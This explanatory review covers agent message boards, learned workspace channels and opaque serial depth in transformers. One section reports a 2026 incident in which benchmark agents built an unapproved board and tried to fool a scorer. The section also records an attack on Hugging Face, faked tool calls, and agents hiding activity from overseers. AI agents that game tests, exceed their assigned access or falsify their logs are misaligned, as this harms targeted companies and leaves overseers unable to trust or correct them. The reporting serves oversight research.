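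Bholani tested this system in 19 scenarios against ReAct, a method in which a language model makes every decision. Both handled all 19 correctly, but this system needed 9 calls to the language model for these decisions and ReAct needed 123. Much of the reduction comes from an ordinary shortest-path algorithm that finds the replacement tools, so the result doesn't show how much the competition between signals contributed.

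### Global Workspace Agents

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, proposes a team of agents modelled directly on Baars's theory. He criticises existing agent boards as passive, because agents have to keep checking them for something to do. His design, Global Workspace Agents, broadcasts each change to all the agents, which prompts them to act. This criticism doesn't apply to Hearsay-II, whose monitor already triggered knowledge sources when the board changed.

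In each cycle, an attention agent retrieves relevant memories, a generator proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each thought from −5 to +5. A fourth agent reads the scores, picks one winner and decides whether to answer the user or think for another cycle. The system is limited to one winning thought per cycle and a maximum number of tokens in short-term memory. When the memory exceeds that maximum, the system archives the details and compacts the rest.

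Shang also wants to prevent the agents from repeating themselves. The system assigns probabilities p₁ to p_K to the clusters that the latest thought might belong to, based on its similarity to each one. It then calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The generator's temperature, which controls how random its output is, depends on H:

T = T_base + α·e^(−βH)

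When H is zero, the temperature is at its maximum of T_base + α. As H rises, the temperature falls towards T_base, and β sets how fast. The idea is that low entropy means the agents are stuck on one theme. But the formula measures how clearly a single thought belongs to one cluster, so a new idea that fits neatly into a different cluster would also raise the temperature.

Shang provides code, prompts and an algorithm but reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the broadcast works better than a blackboard or that the temperature rule breaks a deadlock. The algorithm is less event-driven than the description suggests, because it calls the attention agent, generator, critic and final judge in the same order every cycle. A user would see little of the workspace, since the agent that writes the reply has instructions not to explain the internal reasoning.

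### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, a group of agents set up a board that OpenAI had not planned or approved. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use one specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

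On July 8, one of these agents found a way to leave a message for others and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The main public source for what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

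The agents tried to cheat on the benchmark. Within hours they had found a way to produce flags without breaking into anything, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts for the intended method. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for information about how the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

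As in Hearsay-II, the board had plenty of space but processing was scarce, since each agent had a limited budget. There was no scheduler, so the agents divided the work themselves. One agent with a large budget sent roughly 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had almost used up their budgets and pressing them to run experiments that might ruin the recruited agents' own tasks but would help the group.

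One discovery could redirect most of the group. Early on July 11, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part.

### What investigators could learn from the board

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. By matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them, METR could identify who started the board, follow discoveries as they spread and see the reasons agents gave for joining the attack. The investigators also picked 100 messages at random, looked for their authors in the transcripts, and estimated that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

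The record still had gaps. Some agents communicated through other channels, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also don't know why many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

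OpenAI has published its own technical report, which drew partly on the outside investigation, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on its seven questions. Six closely matched questions that METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

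People can use a board for oversight only if they know it exists. Agents had used an earlier board in June, and OpenAI has since said that agents were using such boards in training from May. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded an internal system and caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system on July 6, which erased the messages on the earlier board, and approved new experiments the next day. The new board appeared on July 8. The outage had revealed unusual activity without anyone reading a message, but the reset removed much of the evidence of what the agents had been doing.

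An overseer who knew about the new board could have seen a warning on the morning of July 10, when an agent posted working login details for Hugging Face about 19 hours before the first successful exploit. But that post was one of more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly ten a minute for five days. Many messages were also hard to understand out of context. The first message gave the agent's task and added little more than "no consumer, seek idea", meaning that no other part of the program used the bug's output. Other agents understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks.

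Even after the event, three investigators could not read everything. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly on agents that searched and summarised the material. These agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. For example, one agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and an account of this did not make clear that it was deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model as the agents doing the analysis, and METR could not rule out that the latter had deliberately misled it.

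## Networks trained to communicate through a shared workspace

Hearsay-II's programmers decided what each knowledge source could post to the blackboard. A neural network can instead learn what to send through training. The designer fixes the size of a channel and trains the network to produce correct answers, and the messages come to contain whatever helped produce those answers. Because nobody chose what the messages mean, researchers have to find out afterwards what they contain and whether the rest of the network uses them.

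### A price on information

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, is a standard way to describe a learned limit. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict, and Z the message that passes through the channel. Training looks for the Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes all the information the message keeps about the input. The second rewards information that helps the prediction, and β sets the weight of that reward.

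For example, suppose the input lists which of four people holds which of four objects, with one object each and all 24 arrangements equally likely, and the question is always who holds the football. A message that copies the whole list carries 4.6 bits, only 2 of which are relevant to the question, so it scores 4.6 − 2β. A message that names only the football's holder scores 2 − 2β, which is lower and therefore better at any β. An empty message scores 0, so sending nothing is best when β is below 1.

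Mutual information is hard to calculate in a large network, so designers often limit the size of the channel instead, for example to a few slots or a few pieces of an image. Such a limit is easy to enforce but only loosely related to the number of bits the channel carries, because each slot holds a vector of numbers.

### An agent that acts on a few patches

Agents that learn to play video games usually receive the entire screen. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, took inattentional blindness as their model and built an agent that acts on only a small part of the screen. The software cuts each frame into patches, an attention layer scores them, and only the highest-scoring patches influence the next move. An evolutionary algorithm trained the agent's 4,000 or so parameters by trying many variations and favouring those that did well in the game.

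In a car-racing game, the agent mostly attended to the borders of the road and shifted to the turns shortly before it steered. In a game based on *Doom*, where the player has to dodge fireballs, it attended to the fireballs and monsters. It ignored most of the rest of the image but still scored higher than earlier methods in both games. Tang and colleagues also found that agents with this bottleneck coped better with changes to their environment.

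The agent did not always select patches sensibly. In *Doom*, it also selected patches from the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the profile photo in the middle, and scores in that game varied widely for every method tested. The selected patches show what the agent could have acted on, but not how much each one mattered to a given move. The rest of the image can also affect the move indirectly, since the network must process every patch to choose among them.

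### Competing for slots

Tang's agent has one narrow channel between its vision and its actions. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues drew on workspace theory to put a narrow channel between the parts of a network, which they call specialists. In a transformer, each input position is a specialist, and in other designs the specialists are separate modules with their own memories. Specialists normally exchange information in pairs, but here they write to a few shared slots and read from those slots instead.

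A cycle begins with writing. Let M be a table with one row per slot and R a table with one row per specialist. The slots update as follows:

M ← softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, with Q = M·W_q, K = R·W_k and V = R·W_v

The three W matrices are learned. Each slot produces a query from its current contents, and each specialist produces a key and a value. The network compares every query with every key, and scaling by d, the length of the keys, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax converts each slot's scores into weights that add to one, so one specialist can gain influence over a slot only if others lose it. The slot receives the weighted mixture of the specialists' values. In a stricter version, only a fixed number of top-scoring specialists (five in one experiment) may write. A gate blends the new contents with the old, so a slot can keep information from one cycle to the next.

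Then all the specialists read, including those that lost the competition. Specialist k, with state hₖ, forms a query qₖ, and each slot j offers a key κⱼ and a value vⱼ:

hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ vⱼ, with sₖⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₖ·κⱼ / √d)

Every specialist reads the same slots but weights them by its own query. It adds the result to its state, does its own processing and starts the next cycle.

With n specialists, pairwise attention needs n² comparisons, while a workspace with m slots needs about n × m comparisons to write and as many to read. In one task, the network divided an image into 256 patches and used eight slots. Pairwise attention among the patches would need 65,536 comparisons, compared with about 4,100 for the workspace. The difference grows with the number of specialists if the number of slots stays fixed.

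The clearest evidence that the limit itself can help comes from the task of predicting how bouncing balls move. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots and measured how cleanly the network assigned different balls to different modules, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
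| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

A workspace with two slots performed worse than no workspace, and one with ten slots performed barely better than none. Only a narrow range of slot counts was useful, and the method provides no way to predict that range for a new task.

Other results were more modest. In a task that involved finding a hidden object at the end of a video, the workspace raised accuracy from 70.8 to 71.3 percent, about as much as results varied between runs. On questions about coloured shapes, networks with a workspace learned faster than ordinary transformers. Emptying the slots at every layer slowed their learning, so part of the benefit came from memory. On 36 pairs of Atari games, a modular network with a workspace typically scored 11 to 13 percent higher than the same network without one.

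Developers of language models did not adopt this design, and the models' positions still attend to one another directly. Later researchers used trained workspaces to transfer skills from one sense to another and to chain simple operations. According to He and Wu, those researchers judged the workspaces by task performance and ablation, but did not test what the networks did with the workspace contents.

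### What happens when slots disappear

Goyal and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of slots. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, instead removed slots from agents that had already learned a task. In this task, an agent in a small grid world briefly sees two cues, a colour and a type of object. It then crosses an empty room and reports the colour, followed by the object. The cues can affect its actions only through a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. New content goes into the first empty slot or, if all are full, overwrites one particular slot, with no competition over what gets written.

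Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points to imitate a program that solves the task perfectly. With four slots, the agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5 percent of episodes. With two, the figure fell to 28.1 percent, and with none it fell to zero. Guessing would succeed about 2 percent of the time.

Two slots may not be enough to hold two cues, because other content takes up space too. When Phua presented distractors after a cue, the cue's trace in the workspace was equally strong at first with two slots and with four. With four slots the trace lasted through four distractors, but with two it was gone by the second. The smaller workspace therefore gave the agent less time to use the cue.

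The fall from 99.5 to 28.1 percent probably overstates the effect of having only two slots. The agents had learned to read four slots at once, and Phua did not retrain them after the cut, so part of the loss may come from disrupting a familiar input. With two slots, agents made the right choice at only 19.6 percent of individual report decisions, which is lower than their rate of getting both reports right, so the two measures must count success differently. Agents without a workspace did very badly, but they had no other way to receive the cues, so that comparison does not show whether a workspace is better than ordinary memory.

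In a smaller test with five agents, a simple decoder could detect a trace of the stimulus inside the agent almost perfectly while the agent waited to report, as long as there was at least one slot (the test covered zero to four). The decoder's task was easier than the agent's, because it only had to make one two-way distinction, while the agent had to report two cues in order. Still, a monitor could have found the relevant information in agents that mostly failed to act on it.

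The workspace also spread errors. Random noise at 4 percent of the normal signal strength cut the accuracy of reports from 100 to 75 percent, and noise at 10 percent reduced it almost to chance. Training with added noise barely helped. Agents with an extra module that monitored the workspace tolerated far more noise, but they did so even when their actions bypassed that module, so the reason is unclear.

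### A network built to be tested

He and Wu designed AFGW, the small language model from the first section, so that they could trace every route a message might take. It answers questions about tiny worlds, each with four objects, four people and four locations. One module reads the records of holders, another reads the records of locations, and the other two have no records and can only compete for the workspace.

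When the question is "Where is the football?", the module with the locations is the receiver and the module with the holders is the sender. In each of the four rounds, both modules form a query from their own state, the question and the current broadcast, and use it to look something up in their records. Every module then writes a packet of 640 numbers. The next broadcast, b, is a weighted sum of the packets p:

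b(r+1) = Σₑ πₑ(r) pₑ(r)

The variable r indexes rounds and e indexes modules. The weights π come from a competition among the four modules and an empty option, so the workspace can stay partly or wholly empty. What the sender writes in the third round reaches the receiver just before its fourth and last lookup.

The part of the network that produces words cannot read the workspace. It receives only the question, the answer so far, and the receiver's final state and final lookup. A message can therefore influence the answer only through the receiver. He and Wu specified which module reads which records and which one answers each type of question. The network learned the rest from correct final answers, including what to send, when to send it and how to use it.

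Their first test is the ablation described in the first section, which checks whether the network needs the channel. With every broadcast set to zero, the four main models answered only 21 to 27 percent of two-part questions about new worlds correctly, about the same as choosing at random among four candidates. He and Wu calculated that an ideal guesser with access only to the receiver's records could have reached 46 to 53 percent. The models had therefore learned to depend on the workspace more than their architecture required.

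### Relay or recombination

He and Wu call it recombination when a receiver looks up the holder's name in its own records, as workspace theory predicts, and relay when the receiver repeats a location the sender has already worked out. Ablation breaks both equally (see the first section).

Most transplants also can't distinguish a receiver that relays the message from one that recombines it with its own records. Suppose Jeff has the football in the current story, Bill has it in the other story, and Bill is in the hospital in both. After a transplant from the other story, both receivers will answer "hospital". He and Wu therefore used only pairs of stories that put Bill in different places, like the pair in the first section, so that ignoring, relaying and recombining the message all lead to different answers.

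AFGW recombined in nearly every transplant and relayed in only 1 percent. Earlier versions with less training got more questions wrong and gave the recombined answer in only 61 to 73 percent of transplants. But in 90 to 96 percent of transplants, they gave the same answer, right or wrong, as when they read the combined story from the start. They had therefore used the message, and most of their failures were ordinary mistakes about the story.

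To check that the test could detect relay, He and Wu built small networks whose wiring determined where the receiver got its information. In two, the receiver had access only to the sender's packet, and in two others it had to use its own records. The test classified all 4,096 cases correctly.

He and Wu made a more demanding comparison between two versions of AFGW with the same architecture. In both, the sender could read all the records, so relaying was possible. During training on two-part questions, they scrambled the receiver's records of the answers in one version, which made those records useless, and left them intact in the other. Both versions had correct records when they answered 512 test questions.

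| Test | Trained with scrambled records | Trained with intact records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, workspace on | 512 | 510 |
| Correct answers, workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Outputs that follow the other story, ordinary transplant | 512 | 512 |
| Relayed answers, transplant with three possible answers | 512 | 0 |
| Recombined answers, transplant with three possible answers | 0 | 512 |

Accuracy, ablation and the ordinary transplant give almost the same results for both models, although one always relays and the other always recombines. As a check, He and Wu altered one module's records after training. The relaying model's answers followed the sender's copy of the facts, and the recombining model's followed the receiver's.

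Scrambling the receiver's records in a random quarter of the training examples was enough to make four further models relay most or all of their answers. When the records were always reliable, every model that He and Wu trained recombined, including those whose sender could have found the answer alone. The training data determined how these networks divided the work, and inspecting the architecture could not have revealed it.

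The distinction affects what an overseer can learn from the channel. When a network recombines, the message identifies Bill, and the overseer also needs the receiver's records to predict the answer. When it relays, the message must already determine the answer, but an overseer watching only the channel cannot see the step inside the sender that produced it.

The messages in AFGW are also unusually easy to read. Part of each packet is a blend of the vectors for words that the module has just looked up. Transplanting only this part produced the recombined answer in 1,741 of 2,048 cases, compared with 41 when only the rest of the packet was transplanted. However, the designers built the word vectors into the packet, and a network that develops its own code may be much harder to decipher.

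### How a message redirects a lookup

The third test traces how a broadcast message changes the answer inside the receiver. The message can change the receiver's query, and therefore what it looks up, or it can affect the receiver's state directly. He and Wu separated these routes with two opposite interventions.

First, they left the transplanted message in place but restored the query that the receiver would normally have used in its final lookup. The receiver returned to its original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, even though the message could still affect its state directly. Then they removed the message and inserted only the query that it had produced. This gave the same output as the full transplant, again in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Changing the query was therefore necessary and sufficient for the effect, which means that the message works by selecting one of the receiver's records.

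Random changes to the query of the same size left more than 90 percent of the transplant's effect intact, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance of the query would push the receiver from Jeff's record to another. He and Wu also used a third story, in which Cara has the football. When they inserted only the query from this story, the network gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without it.

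When the same procedure was applied to the model trained with scrambled records, restoring the receiver's queries never brought back the original answer, as expected if the receiver was passing on a result instead of looking something up.

The fourth test checks whether one message can serve several receivers, as a broadcast should. He and Wu trained a variant with one sender, which knew who held each object, and three receivers, which knew people's locations, colours and access rights. With a single transplanted packet, all three receivers gave their own recombined answers in 84 percent of 1,024 episodes, compared with 3 percent without it. The three receivers never all copied the other story's answers in the same episode.

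He and Wu also built a four-slot workspace in the style of the earlier designs by Goyal and colleagues. They found that its readers used the contents, although the network spread them over several rounds. Transplanting one packet produced the recombined answer in 235 of 512 cases in one model and 213 of 512 in another. Transplanting all the packets that the sender wrote in the first three rounds raised these counts to 432 and 416, almost exactly as many as the models answered correctly when asked about the combined stories without a transplant.

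Competition mattered less in AFGW than it does in workspace theory. He and Wu trained versions in which every module's packet always had the same weight, and these were just as accurate and also recombined. Learned competition mainly concentrated the relevant content in one packet.

### When the modules ignore the workspace

The models whose broadcast had almost no effect, described in the first section, differ from AFGW in two ways. One module can read all the records, and the part that produces words can read the workspace directly. The module with the records can therefore look up the holder, keep the name in its own state and look up the location in the next round. Nothing has to pass between modules, so training on correct answers does not reward the network for sending anything.

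When He and Wu zeroed the workspace at the output, the two models together lost 405 of 2,048 correct answers. Of the lost answers, 298 were to direct questions, such as where a person is, which don't require combining two facts. The workspace was supplying words for the output and contributing almost nothing to the exchange between modules. An ablation that measured only the total loss could therefore be mistaken for evidence of a working broadcast.

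The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. When He and Wu zeroed the workspace, the two models with a second route between their modules lost few answers, because the workspace had been switched off in half of the training examples and the models had learned to cope without it. When He and Wu instead replaced the broadcast with one from another input, the same models lost 96 and 84 of 512 answers.

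### From toy worlds to a pretrained transformer

All of this evidence comes from small networks in artificial worlds. AFGW's facts follow a few fixed sentence patterns and never conflict, and answering each question requires exactly two facts. The designers also chose which module sees which facts, so they could be certain that no information crossed by another route. Engineers rarely divide a large model's knowledge so neatly.

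The mechanism still worked when the task was modestly harder. Without further training, the main models answered 973 of 1,024 two-part questions about worlds with eight people, eight objects and eight locations. Transplants produced the recombined answer in 95 percent of cases, versus 0.4 percent without them.

The test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the pretrained transformer from the first section, was more realistic. The model, which has more than 200 times as many parameters as AFGW, first answered a question about ownership with a person's name. In the next turn it received a register of names and locker codes and had to give that person's code. When He and Wu replaced the internal representation of the name with one from another story, the model gave the recombined answer, the new person's code in the current register, much more often.

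A transformer uses attention where AFGW uses lookups. The transplant changed 72 outputs. Restoring the original attention pattern brought back the original answer in 71 of them, and inserting only the new pattern reproduced the transplant's effect in 71. Random changes of the same size passed both checks in 2 of the 72 cases. So the name seems to have determined which entry the model read, much as it did in AFGW.

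The model also had routes to the answer other than the name. When He and Wu removed the name's specific content from everything that later tokens could attend to, the model still answered 69 of 128 questions correctly, down from 100. They knew where to intervene because their task required the model to state the name before using it. To run any of these tests on a workspace that develops without being designed, researchers first have to find the channel and the components that read it.

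## Why a transformer must write down long reasoning

An ordinary language model has one obvious narrow channel, the text it writes. Within a forward pass, information only moves up through a fixed number of layers. To feed a result from the upper layers back into the lower ones, the model has to write it down as a token. Reasoning that takes more dependent steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass at least partly through the text. This is one of the main reasons to expect a chain of thought to contain something worth monitoring.

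### Up the layers and along the text

Suppose a model with 48 layers has read 1,000 tokens and is processing the next one. Attention lets each layer at the new position use what the model computed at earlier positions, but only the output of the layer below. Layer 10, for example, can read what the earlier positions held after layer 9, but not what they held after layer 30. Information can move any distance along the text, but each move also takes it up a layer, so it reaches the top after at most 48 moves.

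Information from later layers can return to the first layer only through a written token. The software feeds the token into the first layer at the next position, and whatever the token expresses can then go through all 48 layers again.

This limit applies to dependent steps, not to all the information that passes between positions. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) carries at most 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in the residual stream, but later positions can also read that stream through attention. But in the 48-layer model, a result that first appears after layer 40 is available to later positions only from layer 41 upwards, so only eight layers can use it.

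### Twenty squarings

Suppose the model has to start with 3, square it, keep the last three digits, and repeat this until it has done it 20 times. The sequence begins 9, 81, 561, 721. Suppose also that each squaring takes eight layers and that a single forward pass has room for six squarings.

The first pass reaches the sixth number, 281. If the model writes 281, the next pass can start from there and reach the twelfth number, 321. A third pass reaches the eighteenth, 881, and a fourth does the last two squarings and gives the answer, 921. The model has to write at least three intermediate numbers but can leave out the other 16. There are only 1,000 possible three-digit endings, so each takes about 10 bits and fits easily into a 17-bit token, which means that each pass is limited by the number of layers rather than the token's capacity.

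The text must carry these three numbers in some form, but the argument does not guarantee a form that people can read.

The number of steps that remain after every possible shortcut also matters. A parallel machine can add 64 numbers in six rounds instead of 63 steps, by adding 32 pairs at once, then 16 pairs of sums, and so on. Small squaring problems also have shortcuts. For example, the last three digits of the powers of 3 repeat every 100 powers, and someone who knows this can find the answer with less work. Nobody knows a general shortcut for large numbers.

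### What fixed-depth transformers can compute

Theorists study this limit by fixing the number of layers and letting the input grow. One example task is finding the final order of five cups after a list of instructions for rearranging them. A transformer without written steps can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out. Most theorists believe that no other method avoids this problem without written steps. A transformer that writes down the order of the cups after each instruction avoids it, because it only has to apply one instruction at a time.

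*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's expressive power depends on the number of intermediate tokens it generates.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | At most, problems that a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) memory |
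| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed set of states can do, including tracking the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gates in a TC⁰ circuit compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of tokens would help solve. A transformer that writes about n² tokens can decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, but one that writes no steps probably can't do this for large networks. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the positive results by constructing a transformer that imitates a simple computer. It writes one token for each step of the computer and uses attention to retrieve what earlier steps stored.

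The results assume that the precision of the model's numbers can grow with the logarithm of the text length, which is just enough to identify any position in the text. The positive results also assume that each attention head gives equal weight to its best matches, ignores the current position and uses a slightly more flexible form of normalisation than standard models do. Several of the claims about what transformers cannot do depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept.

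Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for such transformers. Without written steps, they can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. The same limit holds if they write a number of tokens logarithmic in the input length. With T tokens, they can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, provided the width of their vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length.

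Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Shallow models could learn modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel. The other three tasks were combining permutations (as with the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits. Models that wrote out their steps needed only a small number of layers for these, while models that didn't needed a great many or failed altogether.

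The experiments support the theory, but the theorems concern inputs of unlimited length and the best possible weights. They don't establish whether a particular 48-layer model could do 20 squarings without writing down the intermediate steps. Even when weights that solve a problem exist, training may never find them.

### Opaque serial depth

A measure for individual models has to say how much serial work fits between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. The depth of a function f is then

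depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path through C)

The minimum covers all circuits that compute f and are not vastly larger than the model. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would give almost any function a low depth. The *opaque* serial depth is the greatest depth between points in the computation that the analyst marks as interpretable, usually the tokens.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum. In the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a multiplication or an activation function (the simple nonlinear step in a neuron) adds 1 to the depth, and a sum of n numbers adds log₂ n, rounded up. A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output therefore has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies the activation function,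 which adds 2. The second multiplies, sums four products in two rounds and applies the activation function, which adds 4. The output multiplies and sums four products, which adds 3.

Depth can be counted the same way for a language model, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for four of Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers, of which 22 attend only to the last 512 tokens and 4 can attend to the whole text. Each of the 22 adds 169 to the depth, and each of the 4 adds 151 + 2·log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. With the steps that convert tokens to vectors and back, the total is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, so doubling the length adds only 8. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the total is 4,490.

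| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, though its results for these models are about 28 percent higher than those they worked out by hand. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. The model had 91 billion parameters and used about 11 billion per token. Its bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce serial depth, which makes sense because the experts add width. But the model also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 versus 48), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

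Other architectures differ much more. In the next table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the vectors and C the number of reasoning steps.

| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous chain of thought, which feeds vectors back in place of words | C × L × (log T + log D) |
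| Lasting memory of activations that the model can reread and rewrite | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole passage of tokens several times | The depth of one revision |

With a continuous chain of thought, doubling the number of reasoning steps doubles the opaque depth, because the model never has to put a result into words. The low figure for text diffusion depends on treating every unfinished draft as interpretable. A reader who sees "The answer is 8" in one draft and "The answer is 7" in the next can tell that the answer changed, but not why.

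### What a bound leaves open

Upper bounds on opaque serial depth are comparable only if they use the same counting rules, because different rules can give very different bounds for the same model. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier figure. Redwood allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several, and two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers fit into a single value.

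Much of the depth also has little to do with reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the four main normalisation steps in each short-range layer of Gemma 3 1B account for 68 of the layer's 169 units of depth. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more extreme case. It runs a repetitive normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its depth by Redwood's count. Each run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so Redwood does not think the procedure could support dangerous hidden reasoning and regards the high figure as a flaw in the measure.

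Even a perfect measurement of depth would describe only what the architecture allows. A trained model performs a long hidden computation only if it learned to do so in training, so a bound of several thousand operations does not show how many useful steps the model can chain together. A low bound also does not mean that the text is readable, because Redwood counts tokens as interpretable if the model first learned their meaning from human text or similar material, even if later training has garbled the chain of thought. Redwood chose this rule so that developers could calculate a model's depth before training it.

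The measure is therefore most useful for comparing designs. By Redwood's count, no open-source model that reasons in text has an opaque depth above 17,000. If past trends continue, the opaque depth of such models will double only every three to four years. Feeding 1,000 vectors back into a model in place of words would immediately multiply its opaque depth by 1,000.

### Answers without written reasoning

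Researchers can also measure hidden reasoning directly by asking a model to answer at once. For many questions, answering at once makes little difference to accuracy. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, presented in 2025, combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. It found large benefits from written reasoning mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, models were almost as accurate without written reasoning, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

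*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) shows how quickly a model's accuracy can fall when an answer takes several steps. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, was right 54 percent of the time when it had to recall one fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, and add a given number to it. When it had to recall two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them, it was right only 21 percent of the time. Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in text, answered 39 percent of the two-fact questions correctly when the researchers suppressed its reasoning.

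A lack of layers cannot explain these failures. A model can look up both facts at the same time, so the task has only two dependent stages, and DeepSeek V3 has dozens of layers. These models used far less serial depth than their architecture allowed.

Low scores may also understate what a model could do. Redwood points out that a model may perform poorly because its training never led it to put much work into an immediate answer. Fine-tuning it on such questions might reveal an ability it already had, but might also teach it a new one. Newer DeepSeek and Kimi models have come out since these tests, so the scores don't show the limits of current systems.

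### Filler tokens

A model that writes no reasoning can sometimes answer better if meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, separate the question from the answer. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute, and the model can use the results through attention when it answers.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) demonstrated this with a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10. A transformer can solve the problem by having each dot add up one pair of strings. In the next layer, each dot checks whether a third string completes its pair, and the answer position then checks whether any dot found one.

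A small four-layer transformer learned to solve 3SUM perfectly when it produced dots before its answer. Without the dots, it did worse as the lists grew longer, even with five times as much training. But it learned to use the dots only after seeing worked solutions that split into independent parts, not solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

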